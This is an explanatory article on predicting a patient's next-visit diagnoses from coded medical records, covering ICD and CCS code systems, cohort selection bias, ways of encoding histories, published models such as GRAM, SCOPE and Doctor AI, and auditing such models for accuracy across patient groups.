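# Predicting a patient's next visit from coded medical history, and checking the predictions across patient groups

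## The prediction task and the records behind it

Next-visit prediction is a medical machine learning task in which a model estimates the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from those that clinicians recorded at past visits. Researchers have worked on it since about 2016, mostly with the kinds of neural networks used for text, because a medical history, like a sentence, is a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary. Related work checks whether such a model is equally accurate for different groups of patients, such as the old and the young, or people with public and private insurance. Both the predictions and these checks depend on how hospitals record diagnoses.

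### What the record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient. The structured part records diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, laboratory results, and details such as age and sex as numbers or items from standard lists. The rest consists of clinicians' notes, images and signals such as heart traces. In *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) report that the share of US hospitals with a certified EHR rose from 9% in 2008 to 99% in 2024, and the share of physicians from 17% to 91%. Most US hospitals therefore have little more than a decade of digital histories that a model could learn from.

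Diagnosis codes are the most important part of the file here. They come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization owns and publishes. The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, adapts it for American clinical use as ICD-10-CM (clinical modification). The United States uses the unmodified ICD-10 to code causes of death on death certificates.

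Physicians and nurses assign some of these codes, and medical coders assign others from the clinical notes. According to CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*, the codes are used in statistics, bills and insurance claims, and public health officials also use them to track disease. Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2021), in *FairLens*, a paper on auditing clinical prediction models, add that hospitals use codes to share patients' histories with one another and that the codes help in evaluating hospital performance. Prediction is a later use, and anyone who trains a model on ICD codes assumes that they represent the patient's health reasonably well, although coders make mistakes and reimbursement gives them reasons to prefer some codes over others.

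ICD-10-CM is a tree with 22 chapters at the top, most of which correspond to a body system or a type of condition. Chapter 19, for example, covers injuries and poisonings and runs from S00 to T88. Each chapter contains three-character categories, and each further character, up to a total of seven, narrows the meaning. S72 is a fracture of the femur, S72.0 is a fracture of its head or neck, and S72.001A is a closed fracture in an unspecified part of the neck of the right femur, at the first stage of treatment. Two codes that begin with the same characters therefore describe related conditions, which is useful information that a model loses if it treats every code as a separate symbol. The tree also changes each year. The trade publisher DecisionHealth counts 190 new codes and 30 deletions in the update for fiscal year 2027.

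A much larger change came on 1 October 2015, when the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth. American hospitals had used ICD-9-CM since 1979, and the CDC said its content was no longer clinically accurate, its structure was too restrictive and its supply of available codes was limited. The diagnosis list grew from 14,025 codes to 68,069. Much of the growth is added detail like that in the fracture example. ICD-9 had a single code, 820.8, for a closed break in an unspecified part of the neck of the femur, and it did not record which leg was broken. One old code therefore often corresponds to several new ones. A patient admitted in 2013 and 2017 has a history coded in both revisions, and the same chronic disease appears under two codes that look unrelated.

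Tens of thousands of codes are also too many to predict one by one, since most are rare. Researchers often merge them with the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), a grouping from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). According to AHRQ's *DXMCCSn* documentation, the single-level version sorts every ICD-9-CM diagnosis into exactly one of 285 categories. Category 1 is tuberculosis, and category 3, "Other Bacterial Infections", pools several less common conditions. A multi-level version arranges these categories in a hierarchy. For example, diseases of the circulatory system include hypertension, which contains category 98 (essential hypertension) and category 99 (hypertension with complications and secondary hypertension). Category 99 splits again into hypertensive heart or kidney disease and other complications.

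The successor to CCS for ICD-10-CM, AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses*, groups more than 70,000 codes into over 530 categories, and a code may belong to more than one. AHRQ allows this because a single ICD-10-CM code sometimes documents two conditions, such as diabetes with kidney disease, or a condition together with a common symptom. For users who need one category per code, AHRQ supplies a default for the principal diagnosis. In prediction, one recorded diagnosis makes one target true under CCS but can make several true under CCSR, so accuracy figures from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

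### The task stated formally

Let C be the list of codes a model can predict. A patient's clinical history is a sequence of visits v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, in order of time, and each visit is a set of codes. Order matters between visits but not within one. For the visit numbered j, the model receives all the earlier visits and returns, for every code c in C, an estimate of

P(c ∈ vⱼ | v₁, …, vⱼ₋₁)

that is, the probability that c will be among the codes of visit j, given everything in visits 1 to j−1. These probabilities need not add up to one, since a visit usually carries several codes. Machine-learning researchers describe such a problem as multi-label.

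An invented patient has codes for hypertension and type 2 diabetes at the first admission, and for those two plus heart failure at the second. Before the third admission, a model might give hypertension a score of 0.85, diabetes 0.8, heart failure 0.7, chronic kidney disease 0.3, and a fractured wrist 0.01. The codes recorded at the third admission then show how accurate these predictions were. The first admission has no history to predict it from, so a patient with five visits provides four test cases. The input and output may use different code lists. Panigutti and colleagues, for example, trained Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network from 2016, to take in ICD-9 codes and predict CCS categories.

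They used MIMIC-IV, a free database of patients from a Boston hospital, and kept the 43,697 patients with at least two admissions coded in ICD-9, who had 164,411 admissions in total. Excluding each patient's first admission leaves 120,714 to predict. The average admission had about 11 of the 8,259 codes in the data. A model that gave every code a probability of zero would be right about more than 99.8% of them but useless, so researchers look at how high the model ranks the true codes instead of counting correct answers.

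Predicting one named outcome is a narrower problem than predicting the next visit. A readmission model typically returns the probability that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. The developer chooses the event and the time window in advance, and the hospital can set a threshold above which a nurse telephones the patient. Next-visit prediction has no preset event, time window or threshold. The model scores hundreds of conditions together, and the next visit may be four days or four years away.

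The task assumes that the patient has a next visit and that the same data source records it. Patients who die, stay well or move to a different provider have no next visit in the data, so the model learns only from people who came back. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a probability of 0.6 for heart failure means that about 60% of similar patients who returned had that code at their next visit, not that the patient has a 60% risk of developing heart failure.

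### The scale of the research

In a systematic review, *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*, Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues (2025) searched four databases for peer-reviewed work up to 15 May 2023 that trained deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) on sequences of diagnosis codes. The 84 studies that met their criteria included 128 prediction tasks. The most common was next-visit diagnosis (30), followed by heart failure (18) and mortality (17).

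The 125 training datasets had a median of 29,256 patients and ranged from 1,095 to more than 5.2 million. Models trained on more patients tended to rank patients by risk more accurately. A quarter of the datasets were MIMIC-III, the intensive care database that preceded MIMIC-IV. Its patients are sicker than a general hospital population and their visits are closer together, so a model that does well on them may do worse in an ordinary clinic.

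Only 7 of the 84 studies tested whether their model held up in any respect outside the setting where it was developed, and only 4 of those tested it at another location or institution. Two of the four, Doctor AI and KAME, predicted next-visit diagnoses. Of the 84 studies, three tested performance across demographic groups and four used ethnicity as an explicit input. For nearly all of these models, the published accuracy was measured only in the setting where the model was developed, so a hospital elsewhere would have to test the model on its own patients.

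Hama and colleagues also rated 59 of the 84 studies at high risk of bias, chiefly because patients without the outcome far outnumbered those with it and the analyses did not adequately account for this. The figure is rough because a single reviewer made the ratings, using a checklist that, as the review acknowledges, was not designed for deep learning. The search also predates the much larger models of the past three years.

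### Uses, and how far hospitals have gone

The simplest use for a next-visit prediction is early warning. If a patient has a high predicted probability of heart failure, a clinic can call them in before an emergency. A care coordinator might use the whole list of predicted diagnoses to arrange kidney tests or a specialist appointment for someone with several likely complications. Decision-support software shows a clinician the likely diagnoses while the patient is in the room.

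Hospitals already use prediction widely, but mostly in the form of single risk scores. ASTP/ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About 92% of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks. The numbers come from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered, weighted to correct for non-response. Its definition of predictive AI covered readmission scores, early disease detection and forecasts of missed appointments, but it had no separate entry for predicting a full set of diagnoses. Adoption was 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent ones.

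A single score can measurably help patients when someone is ready to act on it. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a study by the RWJBarnabas hospital system and Rutgers University in the journal *NEJM AI*. The hospitals connected the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for the risk that an inpatient's condition will worsen, to automatic alerts for rapid response teams, and mortality fell by 18%. Next-visit prediction has been slower to reach the ward, partly because there is no obvious team to act on a ranked list of thirty possible diagnoses.

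The closest commercial counterpart is Curiosity, a family of models from Epic, the company behind the Deterioration Index. Epic's software holds 43.7% of the US market for acute-care EHRs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Curiosity learns from diagnoses, medications and laboratory results in Cosmos, a collection of more than 300 million de-identified patient records, according to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026). Cosmos is about ten thousand times the size of the median dataset in the 2025 review. The models simulate a patient's future event by event. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), the research paper behind them, argues that one set of simulations can answer many clinical questions without a separate model for each.

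Epic says that its own product, Curiosity, beat purpose-built models in a majority of 78 comparisons. The company also said that it would evaluate the models case by case before putting them into daily use. It planned to give researchers access from February 2026, and at its annual user meeting later that year it announced new tools that included predictions based on Cosmos. Prediction from the whole record is only now moving from research into products, several years after the single risk score did.

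### Black boxes, patient groups and audits

In the ASTP/ONC survey, 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their EHR vendor. Such a model is usually a black box to the hospital, which can enter a clinical history and see the prediction but not how the model produced it. The vendor may keep the code secret, or the model may have so many numerical weights that reading them would explain nothing, and often both are true.

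An audit here is a systematic check of whether such a model performs equally well for different patients. In the version Panigutti and colleagues propose, someone at the hospital with technical training and knowledge of the clinical setting runs the model on the hospital's own past records before clinicians start to use it. For each visit after a patient's first, the auditor feeds in the earlier visits and compares the prediction with the codes the hospital recorded. The auditor does not need access to the vendor's code or training data, only permission to query the model as often as the audit requires.

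The auditor then compares results by patient group. A group is a set of patients who share one or more attributes, such as "women" or "white women over 65 on Medicare", the US public insurance programme for older people. Age and insurance change over time, so a patient can belong to different groups at different visits. The attributes need not be among the model's inputs. A model that never receives a patient's ethnicity can still be less accurate for one ethnic group, for instance because its training data contained few patients from that group. Panigutti and colleagues leave the auditor to judge whether a difference between groups is a fault or has a sound medical reason.

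In the ASTP/ONC survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, including 57% that said they had evaluated all or most of them. Another 21% did not know whether they had.

These checks matter partly because clinicians may not catch the model's mistakes, even though the software only advises them. People tend to over-rely on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. Panigutti and colleagues, citing a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, give this bias as a reason to audit a model before it reaches its users. If a model regularly ranks heart failure too low for one group of patients, a clinician who trusts the list is less likely to order the test that would reveal the disease. These errors harm the same group each time, whereas random errors would be spread across all patients. A missed diagnosis also never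 becomes a code, so the model's predictions will agree with the hospital's records when the hospital later compares them.

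## Turning a patient's record into model input

Before a model can learn from hospital records, someone has to decide which patients to keep, which list of codes to use, and how to write each history as numbers. The model cannot use any information that these steps remove.

### Which patients stay in the data

Panigutti and colleagues started from all of MIMIC-IV, which then held 383,220 patients with 524,520 hospital admissions between 2008 and 2019. They filtered for ICD-9 coding and at least two admissions, which left 11% of the patients (43,697) and 31% of the admissions. These patients average 3.76 admissions each, and one has 146.

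The task requires patients to have at least two admissions, but keeping only ICD-9 codes is a convenience that spares researchers from reconciling two revisions of the code list. The ICD-9 rule removes every patient who first came to the hospital after the switch to ICD-10 and cuts short the histories of those who came both before and after it. *Risk Horizons* (2026) reports that about 63% of the diagnosis codes of MIMIC-IV patients with two or more visits are ICD-10, all of which the rule discards, though the share may differ between releases of the database. An audit on the remaining data measures how a model performs on patients from before October 2015.

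The same minimum number of visits can produce very different patient populations. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) required at least two visits per patient in both main datasets of *GRAM*, a paper on code hierarchies. The 258,555 patients from Sutter Health, a Californian provider, were between 50 and 90 years old and averaged 54 visits with about two codes each. The 7,499 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III averaged 2.7 visits with 13 codes each. *ExBEHRT* (2023) describes a model trained with a higher minimum of five coded visits per patient, which left 5.4 million people from a database covering more than 106 million.

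Patients with one recorded visit differ systematically from other patients, because they include people who stay well, change provider or cannot afford to come back. *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026), a critique of a heart failure model that left out such patients, argues that testing mainly on frequent users of care can inflate accuracy. The model may do worse on people with short or scattered histories, who often belong to vulnerable groups.

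How far a filter skews the data depends on the hospital. *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve Electronic Health Record* (2025), a study of methods in dementia research, looked at keeping only patients whose primary care doctor works within the health system. Such patients generally have more education and a higher socioeconomic status. In the study's cohort, however, patients with and without such a doctor had similar levels of education, so the filter may have skewed the data little there.

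The minimum visit count matters for the audit because whether a patient meets it can depend on the same attributes that the auditor compares. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates selection into EHR data using variables from earlier literature, including race, education, income, housing and health insurance. Suppose people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes, are less likely to return to the same hospital. The audit then includes only the Medicaid patients who did return, and it cannot measure the model's errors for the rest. The critique of the heart failure model recommends comparing the people a filter removes with those it keeps, trying several minimum visit counts, and reporting accuracy separately for patients with few and many visits.

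Steps that look purely technical can also remove patients. *BiPETE* (2025), which describes a model of the risk of alcohol and substance use disorders, reports losses from extracting codes and mapping them to standard vocabularies. Many records had too few usable visits after these steps, and 22% of the samples in a depression cohort and 39% in a post-traumatic stress disorder cohort were lost.

A model that learns to predict the next event instead of the next visit can use almost every patient's record, since even one visit contains many events. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained on records from 2,027,582 patients at a Toronto children's hospital. The records had a median span of one day, so requiring at least two visits would have excluded a large share of the patients.

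### Which codes go in and which come out

Many researchers, including Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) in *Doctor AI*, give a model detailed codes as input but have it predict broader categories. The GRAM study predicted 283 CCS groups, on the grounds that this made training faster, predictions better and analysis easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare*, also used 7,499 MIMIC-III patients but predicted 171 categories from the second level of the ICD-9 tree. Guessing correctly is easier with 171 options than with 283, so the two studies' accuracy figures are not comparable even though the patients come from the same source.

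Researchers can also shorten the input list, most simply by cutting each code to its first three characters. In the *BiPETE* data this reduced 32,662 ICD-10 codes to 1,625 in one cohort and 21,137 to 1,469 in the other. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) argues against the practice with examples from ICD-9. The three-digit code 250 covers both well-controlled type 2 diabetes and type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Code 427 includes both a harmless fast heartbeat and ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes if untreated. The paper does not measure how much shortening the codes worsens prediction, leaving that to future work.

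The GRAM study tested the effect of grouping codes, and its results are more mixed than these examples suggest. As a baseline, Choi and colleagues replaced every input code with its direct parent in the CCS hierarchy, which cut the MIMIC-III list from 4,893 codes to 526. A plain recurrent neural network (a network that reads visits one after another) predicted next-visit diagnoses better with the 526 parents than with the full list, whether the diagnosis was rare or common. For predicting the onset of heart failure among 30,727 Sutter patients, the parents did better than the full codes when the network trained on a fifth of the data and slightly worse when it trained on all of it, so the extra detail helped only when there were enough patients to learn it from.

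A compromise is to keep common codes in full and merge only the rare ones. *TWICE* (2026), a model of intensive care patients, gives a code its own entry if it appears in the records of at least 0.5% of training patients. Rarer codes become their parent category, and if the parent is rare too, the code becomes a general "other" entry for its type. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) keeps the labels that make up 99% of occurrences of each event type and sends the rest to "other". A third approach is to drop rare codes. According to *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), the Stanford model CLMBR keeps the 65,536 most frequent codes and ignores all others.

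Each of these cut-offs depends on how common a code is in the whole dataset. A disease that is common in one small ethnic group can therefore fall below the cut-off and lose its code, leaving the model with less information about that group than about others.

Records from different periods or hospitals also have to use one vocabulary. Converting ICD-9 to ICD-10 lets a researcher keep a patient's whole history, but a conversion table cannot add detail that the old code lacked, such as which leg was broken. Moving a finished model to another hospital is harder. When Guo and colleagues applied their Toronto models to MIMIC-IV, 69.8% of the events there had no entry in the Toronto vocabulary. The best transferred model had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model trained from scratch on MIMIC-IV. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient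 who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the gap probably comes from moving between children and adults, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the vocabulary mismatch.

### One patient, encoded three ways

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020), a paper on explaining predictions, gives a small example of a clinical history in ICD-9 codes. At the first visit the patient had 433.10, a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without a stroke, and 453.81, a clot in a superficial vein of the arm. The second visit had only 453.81. The third had 453.81 again and two new codes, 788.5 (very low urine output) and 790.01 (a sudden drop in the share of red cells in the blood). The paper describes 453.81 as chronic because it appears at every visit, although the code's official label begins with "acute". From the codes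 alone, a model cannot distinguish between a lasting clot, a series of new clots, and an old diagnosis that a coder copied forward.

The simplest encoding is the multi-hot vector, a list with one position for every code in the vocabulary. A position holds 1 if the visit has that code and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of only these four codes, the three visits look like this:

| Visit | 433.10 | 453.81 | 788.5 | 790.01 |
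|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This history gives two training examples. In the first, the model receives row 1 and should predict the codes in row 2. In the second, it receives rows 1 and 2 and should predict the codes in row 3. To predict a fourth visit, the model receives all three rows.

The FairLens data has 8,259 codes, so each row would have that many positions, and the whole history would contain six ones among 24,777 numbers. The length is wasteful, but a bigger problem is that the vectors don't show which conditions are similar. The *Doctor XAI* paper gives the example of three patients, one with food poisoning, one with a broken hand and one with a broken wrist. Their vectors are all equally far apart, although two of the patients have nearly the same injury.

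Learned embeddings address both problems. An embedding is a short list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that stands for one code. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them along with the rest of the model, so codes that tend to precede similar diagnoses end up with similar lists. A visit becomes the sum of the embeddings of its codes. If the embedding of 433.10 were (0.9, 0.1) and that of 453.81 were (0.7, 0.3), the first visit would be (1.6, 0.4). In the usual notation this is

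vₜ = tanh(E xₜ)

where xₜ is the multi-hot vector of visit t, E is the table of embeddings with one column per code, and the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The first visit then becomes roughly (0.92, 0.38). A sum is the same in any order, which suits a visit that is an unordered set.

The table E has about 1.65 million adjustable values, 200 for each of the 8,259 codes. Training changes a code's column only when that code appears in a patient's history, so a code that occurs five times keeps an embedding close to its random starting point.

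The third encoding writes the history as a sequence of tokens, like the text given to a language model. The example becomes nine tokens: 433.10, 453.81, an end-of-visit marker, 453.81, another marker, 453.81, 788.5, 790.01, and a final marker. The model keeps a separate embedding for each token instead of adding up the codes in a visit. This makes the input longer, but the model can relate the artery code from the first visit directly to the blood count code from the third. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, usually read records in this form. One of the first for health records was BEHRT (2020), which represents each diagnosis as the sum of four embeddings, for the code, the patient's age, the position in the sequence, and the segment, which helps separate one visit from the next.

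### Adding medical knowledge to the embeddings

Ordinary embeddings of rare codes are poor because there is little data behind them. The ICD and CCS hierarchies contain relevant knowledge already, since a rare kind of clot is still a clot. GRAM uses that knowledge by giving an embedding to every node of the hierarchy, including the broad categories that never appear in a record. The final embedding of code i is a weighted average of its own basic embedding and those of its ancestors:

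gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ

Here j runs over the code itself and all its ancestors, eⱼ is the basic embedding of node j, and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one. A small neural network scores how well each ancestor fits the code, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Training adjusts the weights together with the predictions, so nobody has to decide in advance how far up the tree to go when representing a rare code.

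The weights GRAM learned for heart failure prediction are mostly what a person would choose. Unspecified essential hypertension is very common, and nearly all its weight went to the code itself. "Other pneumothorax", a form of collapsed lung, is rare and has only five sibling codes, so most of its weight went to its highest ancestor. A rare jaw joint disorder with 139 siblings put most of its weight on its immediate parent, which had plenty of data from its other children.

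Choi and colleagues divided the diagnoses to be predicted into five bands by how often they occur in the training data. For each band, they measured how often a diagnosis that did occur was among the model's 20 highest-scored guesses. The table gives the percentages for MIMIC-III. In the GRAM+ version, the basic embeddings start from counts of how often codes and ancestors occur in the same visit, instead of from random numbers.

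| Diagnoses, by frequency | Plain network | Plain network, parent codes | GRAM | GRAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest fifth | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Second fifth | 7.3 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| Middle fifth | 18.0 | 24.6 | 19.4 | 26.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 23.7 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| Most common fifth | 62.4 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 62.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 10 percentage points is the difference between the plain network and GRAM+ in the second row. GRAM without the better starting values did worse than simply replacing every code with its parent, in all five bands and on the Sutter data. GRAM+ did better than the parent codes on the rarer diagnoses and worse on the more common ones. The hierarchy itself clearly matters, because a control that gave each code random ancestors did worse than the plain network throughout. In the heart failure task, GRAM did better than both the plain network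 and the parent codes. Its AUROC was 0.822 with a fifth of the training data, against 0.794 for the plain network, and 0.845 against 0.831 with all the training data. The MIMIC-III test set had only about 1,100 patients, and the paper gives no margins of error, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

A hierarchy still misses some relationships. ICD-9 puts "chronic diastolic heart failure" (428.32) and "rheumatic heart failure (congestive)" (398.91) in different branches, although both are heart failure, as their names show. Ma and colleagues therefore built each code's embedding from its text description. They ran a small convolutional network over ready-made word vectors, in windows of two, three and four words. The network kept the strongest response for each pattern it detected, and these responses together form the embedding. They added such embeddings to six existing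 prediction models. On MIMIC-III, the share of true categories among the top 20 predictions rose from 68.9% to 72.0% for a plain recurrent network, but only from 71.3% to 72.0% for GRAM, which already used the hierarchy. The gain was mostly in rare diagnoses. Two of the models correctly predicted some of the rarest quarter of categories only when they used descriptions. The descriptions made almost no difference for the most common quarter.

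Transformers can use the hierarchy as well. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave each code in a BEHRT-style model up to three extra embeddings, one each for the code's first one, two and three characters. For the hip fracture code S72.001A, these prefixes are S, S7 and S72. In a second model, they linked codes to their ancestors in a graph that also recorded which diagnoses occur together. They mapped the ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 and tested seven combinations of levels in each model on two MIMIC-IV tasks. AUROC improved significantly in 26 of the 28 comparisons.

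The hierarchy improved predictions only slightly. For readmission within 30 days, the best version of the first model scored 0.692, compared with 0.681 without the hierarchy, and the best graph version scored 0.711, compared with 0.699. On intensive care data from other US hospitals, the first model lost nearly all of this benefit. The graph model kept some of it (0.587 compared with 0.565), but neither score is far above chance. Neither task was next-visit diagnosis, where rare codes matter more, so the results may understate how much the hierarchy helps there.

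*TWICE* achieves part of the same effect without extra components by splitting each ICD-10 code into up to three tokens. For example, S72.001A becomes S72, 00 and 1A, so all femur fracture codes share the first token.

### Time, order and length

None of the encodings so far records how much time passed between visits. A researcher can insert tokens that stand for ranges of elapsed time, such as "one to two weeks". The model can also use the patient's age in days as the position of each event, so that the distance between positions reflects the time between events. The third option is to give the model only the order of events.

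Diagnosis codes within a visit have no true order, but a token sequence has to put them in one. *TWICE* sorts codes of the same type alphabetically when they share a timestamp, so their order is consistent but carries no medical information.

The time a code enters the record can also mislead. Chanci, Abed and colleagues (2026), in *PEDSFM*, left diagnosis codes out of a model of children's intensive care stays because hospitals generally finalise them after discharge. A model that uses the final codes to predict what happens during the stay has information from the future, an error called data leakage. Next-visit prediction mostly avoids this because the codes from earlier visits are usually complete before the next one begins. The problem returns if a hospital readmits the patient within days or if someone uses the model during a stay.

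Many newer models read laboratory results and vital signs, which are numbers, in addition to diagnosis codes. The usual method is to sort all the training values of a test into ten equally large bins and record only the bin. Three of the 2026 pipelines do this: *TWICE*, *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* and *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*. Binning can discard differences that matter for a patient's safety. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Before Training* that potassium readings of 5.5 and 7.0 are both too high but carry different cardiac risks, and that ten bins would probably put them together. Chanci and colleagues instead kept the numbers, partly because the normal range of a child's heart rate or blood pressure changes with age.

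Laboratory data also make histories very long. The three-visit example has nine tokens, and even the MIMIC-IV patient with 146 admissions would have only about 1,600 diagnosis codes at the average number per admission. In the hospital data of *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, the median patient had 20,232 tokens, and 90% of all tokens were vital signs and laboratory results. A model can process only a fixed number of tokens at once, so long records must be cut, usually by dropping the oldest part. One way to shorten records is to merge tokens that often occur side by side into a single token, which *Sequence Composition* does within each medical event.

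### Controlled tests of these choices

Until recently, researchers chose among these options without testing them against each other. Two 2026 studies varied them one at a time and kept the rest of the model fixed.

Guo and colleagues trained eight transformers on the Toronto data, one for each combination of three choices. They varied whether a test and its value share one token or use two, whether time enters as age-based positions or as separate time tokens, and whether the record includes steps such as ordering a test and collecting the sample. Each model had a core of 115.6 million parameters and went through the training data five times. They then froze the models and fitted a simple classifier on top for each of 74 predictions, such as abnormal laboratory results, transfusions and readmission.

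Lee and colleagues trained 156 smaller models on MIMIC-IV, using two transformer designs and three random starts for each configuration. They trained each model for at most five passes through the data, stopping earlier if it no longer improved. Simple classifiers used the first 24 hours of a hospital stay to predict 37 outcomes, grouped into eight families, over the next 24 hours.

| Choice | Children's hospital, 74 tasks | MIMIC-IV, eight outcome families |
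|---|---|---|
| One token for test and value, instead of two | Better in 73 tasks, by 0.008 AUROC on average | Better in all eight, significantly in six |
| Order of events only, instead of time tokens | Better by 0.003 AUROC | Slightly better in all eight, significantly in five |
| More than ten bins per test | Not tested | No consistent gain |
| Scaled numbers instead of bins | Not tested | Worse in all eight, by 0.05 to 0.06 AUROC where that measure applies |

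The clearest result is that a test and its value should share a token. With separate tokens, the same "top bin" token can follow glucose or creatinine, and the model has to learn from limited data that it means high blood sugar after glucose and failing kidneys after creatinine. Guo and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the values, and the advantage of sharing a token disappeared. The result therefore applies to Epic's Curiosity, which uses separate tokens according to Lee and colleagues, but not to a model that reads only diagnosis codes.

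Surprisingly, time tokens did worse in both studies than no information about gaps at all, perhaps because they lengthen the sequence and break it up. Age-based positions were better than order alone by 0.003 in Toronto, but on adult patients their advantage over time tokens was no longer significant. Al Attrach and colleagues (2025), cited by Lee and colleagues, found no significant change on four MIMIC-IV tasks when they removed explicit time information. Gaps between visits may matter more when a model predicts years ahead than in these tests, most of which covered a single hospital stay.

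The poor result for unbinned numbers may not apply to Chanci and colleagues' children's model. Lee and colleagues tested a method that multiplies one shared embedding by the value, whereas the children's model combines each value with the embedding of its test.

Lee and colleagues also compared the original MIMIC-IV events with a version in a standard format for intensive care data, which clinicians had designed to keep the most informative events. The format reduced the vocabulary from 17,752 entries to 397 and the training data from 685 million tokens to 196 million. Predictions improved in four of the eight families, including hospital outcomes such as death, and did not change significantly in two. They worsened for organ support, such as starting dialysis, and for electrolytes, such as potassium. A small, well-chosen vocabulary can therefore improve predictions overall while leaving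 out information that matters for some patients.

Neither study predicted the diagnoses of the next visit, and nearly all the differences were a few hundredths of AUROC or less. Both trained every version on the same short schedule, so a design that needs more data or longer training would have looked worse than it is.

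## Training a model to predict the next visit

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute predictions, until its predictions for past visits match what clinicians recorded as closely as possible. Models range from simple classifiers with a few thousand parameters to language models with billions. The simple models still perform better than one might expect of older methods.

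### One classifier per diagnosis

The most direct approach is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each diagnosis. In *SCOPE*, Mukherjee, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023) did this for office visits at Stanford. They started with records of 2.7 million patients from 2008 to 2016, dropped every code that appeared in fewer than 500 people, and kept the 524,198 patients who still had at least two visits. They then shortened the ICD-10 codes to three characters and left out symptoms, external causes and other codes that do not name a disease. This left 583 diagnoses to predict, about 40% of the three-character categories they considered relevant.

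Every classifier receives the same inputs: age, sex, the diagnoses of the past ten years and the laboratory results of the past year. The inputs form one pooled list, which does not show whether heart failure came before or after kidney disease. Mukherjee and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs.

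The researchers randomly discarded visits without the diagnosis until half of the remaining visits had it, so that a classifier could not do well by always answering no. This makes the scores too high. If 1% of visits carry a diagnosis, balancing keeps only one in 99 of the others, which multiplies the odds by 99. A visit with a true probability of 5% then gets a score of about 84%. Mukherjee and colleagues corrected the scores afterwards with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed frequency of the diagnosis among visits with similar scores and keeps the scores in the same order.

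The random forests did slightly better than logistic regression on the validation patients, with a median AUROC across diagnoses of 0.906 against 0.899. On the final test, the median was 0.904 overall and 0.796 for first onsets, where the patient's history does not already contain the code being predicted. Most of the predictive information came from past diagnoses. Classifiers that used only past diagnoses reached 0.896, while those that used only laboratory results reached 0.758.

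The Stanford team also retrained Doctor AI, the 2016 recurrent network, on the same patients. When both designs used only diagnosis codes as input, the separate classifiers had the higher AUROC. Doctor AI had the higher AUPRC, which is high only if the visits with the diagnosis rank at the very top. For first onsets, Doctor AI had the higher AUROC and the classifiers had the higher AUPRC. Neither design was clearly better, although Doctor AI's developers had found that it far outperformed logistic regression. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the earlier logistic regression did badly because it was not corrected for the imbalance between common and rare codes.

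Separate classifiers are easy to maintain. A hospital can add a diagnosis by training one more classifier, and if a disease becomes more common, it can recalibrate only the classifier for that disease. But each classifier is trained from scratch. A code at the 500-patient threshold has about 300 patients in the training set, and the classifier for one rare kidney disease can't use what the classifier for another has learned.

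### Doctor AI: one network for all codes

A single network can share what it learns across diagnoses. In the Doctor AI paper, Choi and colleagues trained one on 263,706 primary care patients of Sutter Health, who averaged 55 visits with about three codes per visit. The records came from a case-control study of heart failure, so people with that disease are probably over-represented. The network takes in 38,594 diagnosis, drug and procedure codes and predicts 1,778 categories, of which 1,183 are three-digit ICD-9 groups and 595 are drug classes.

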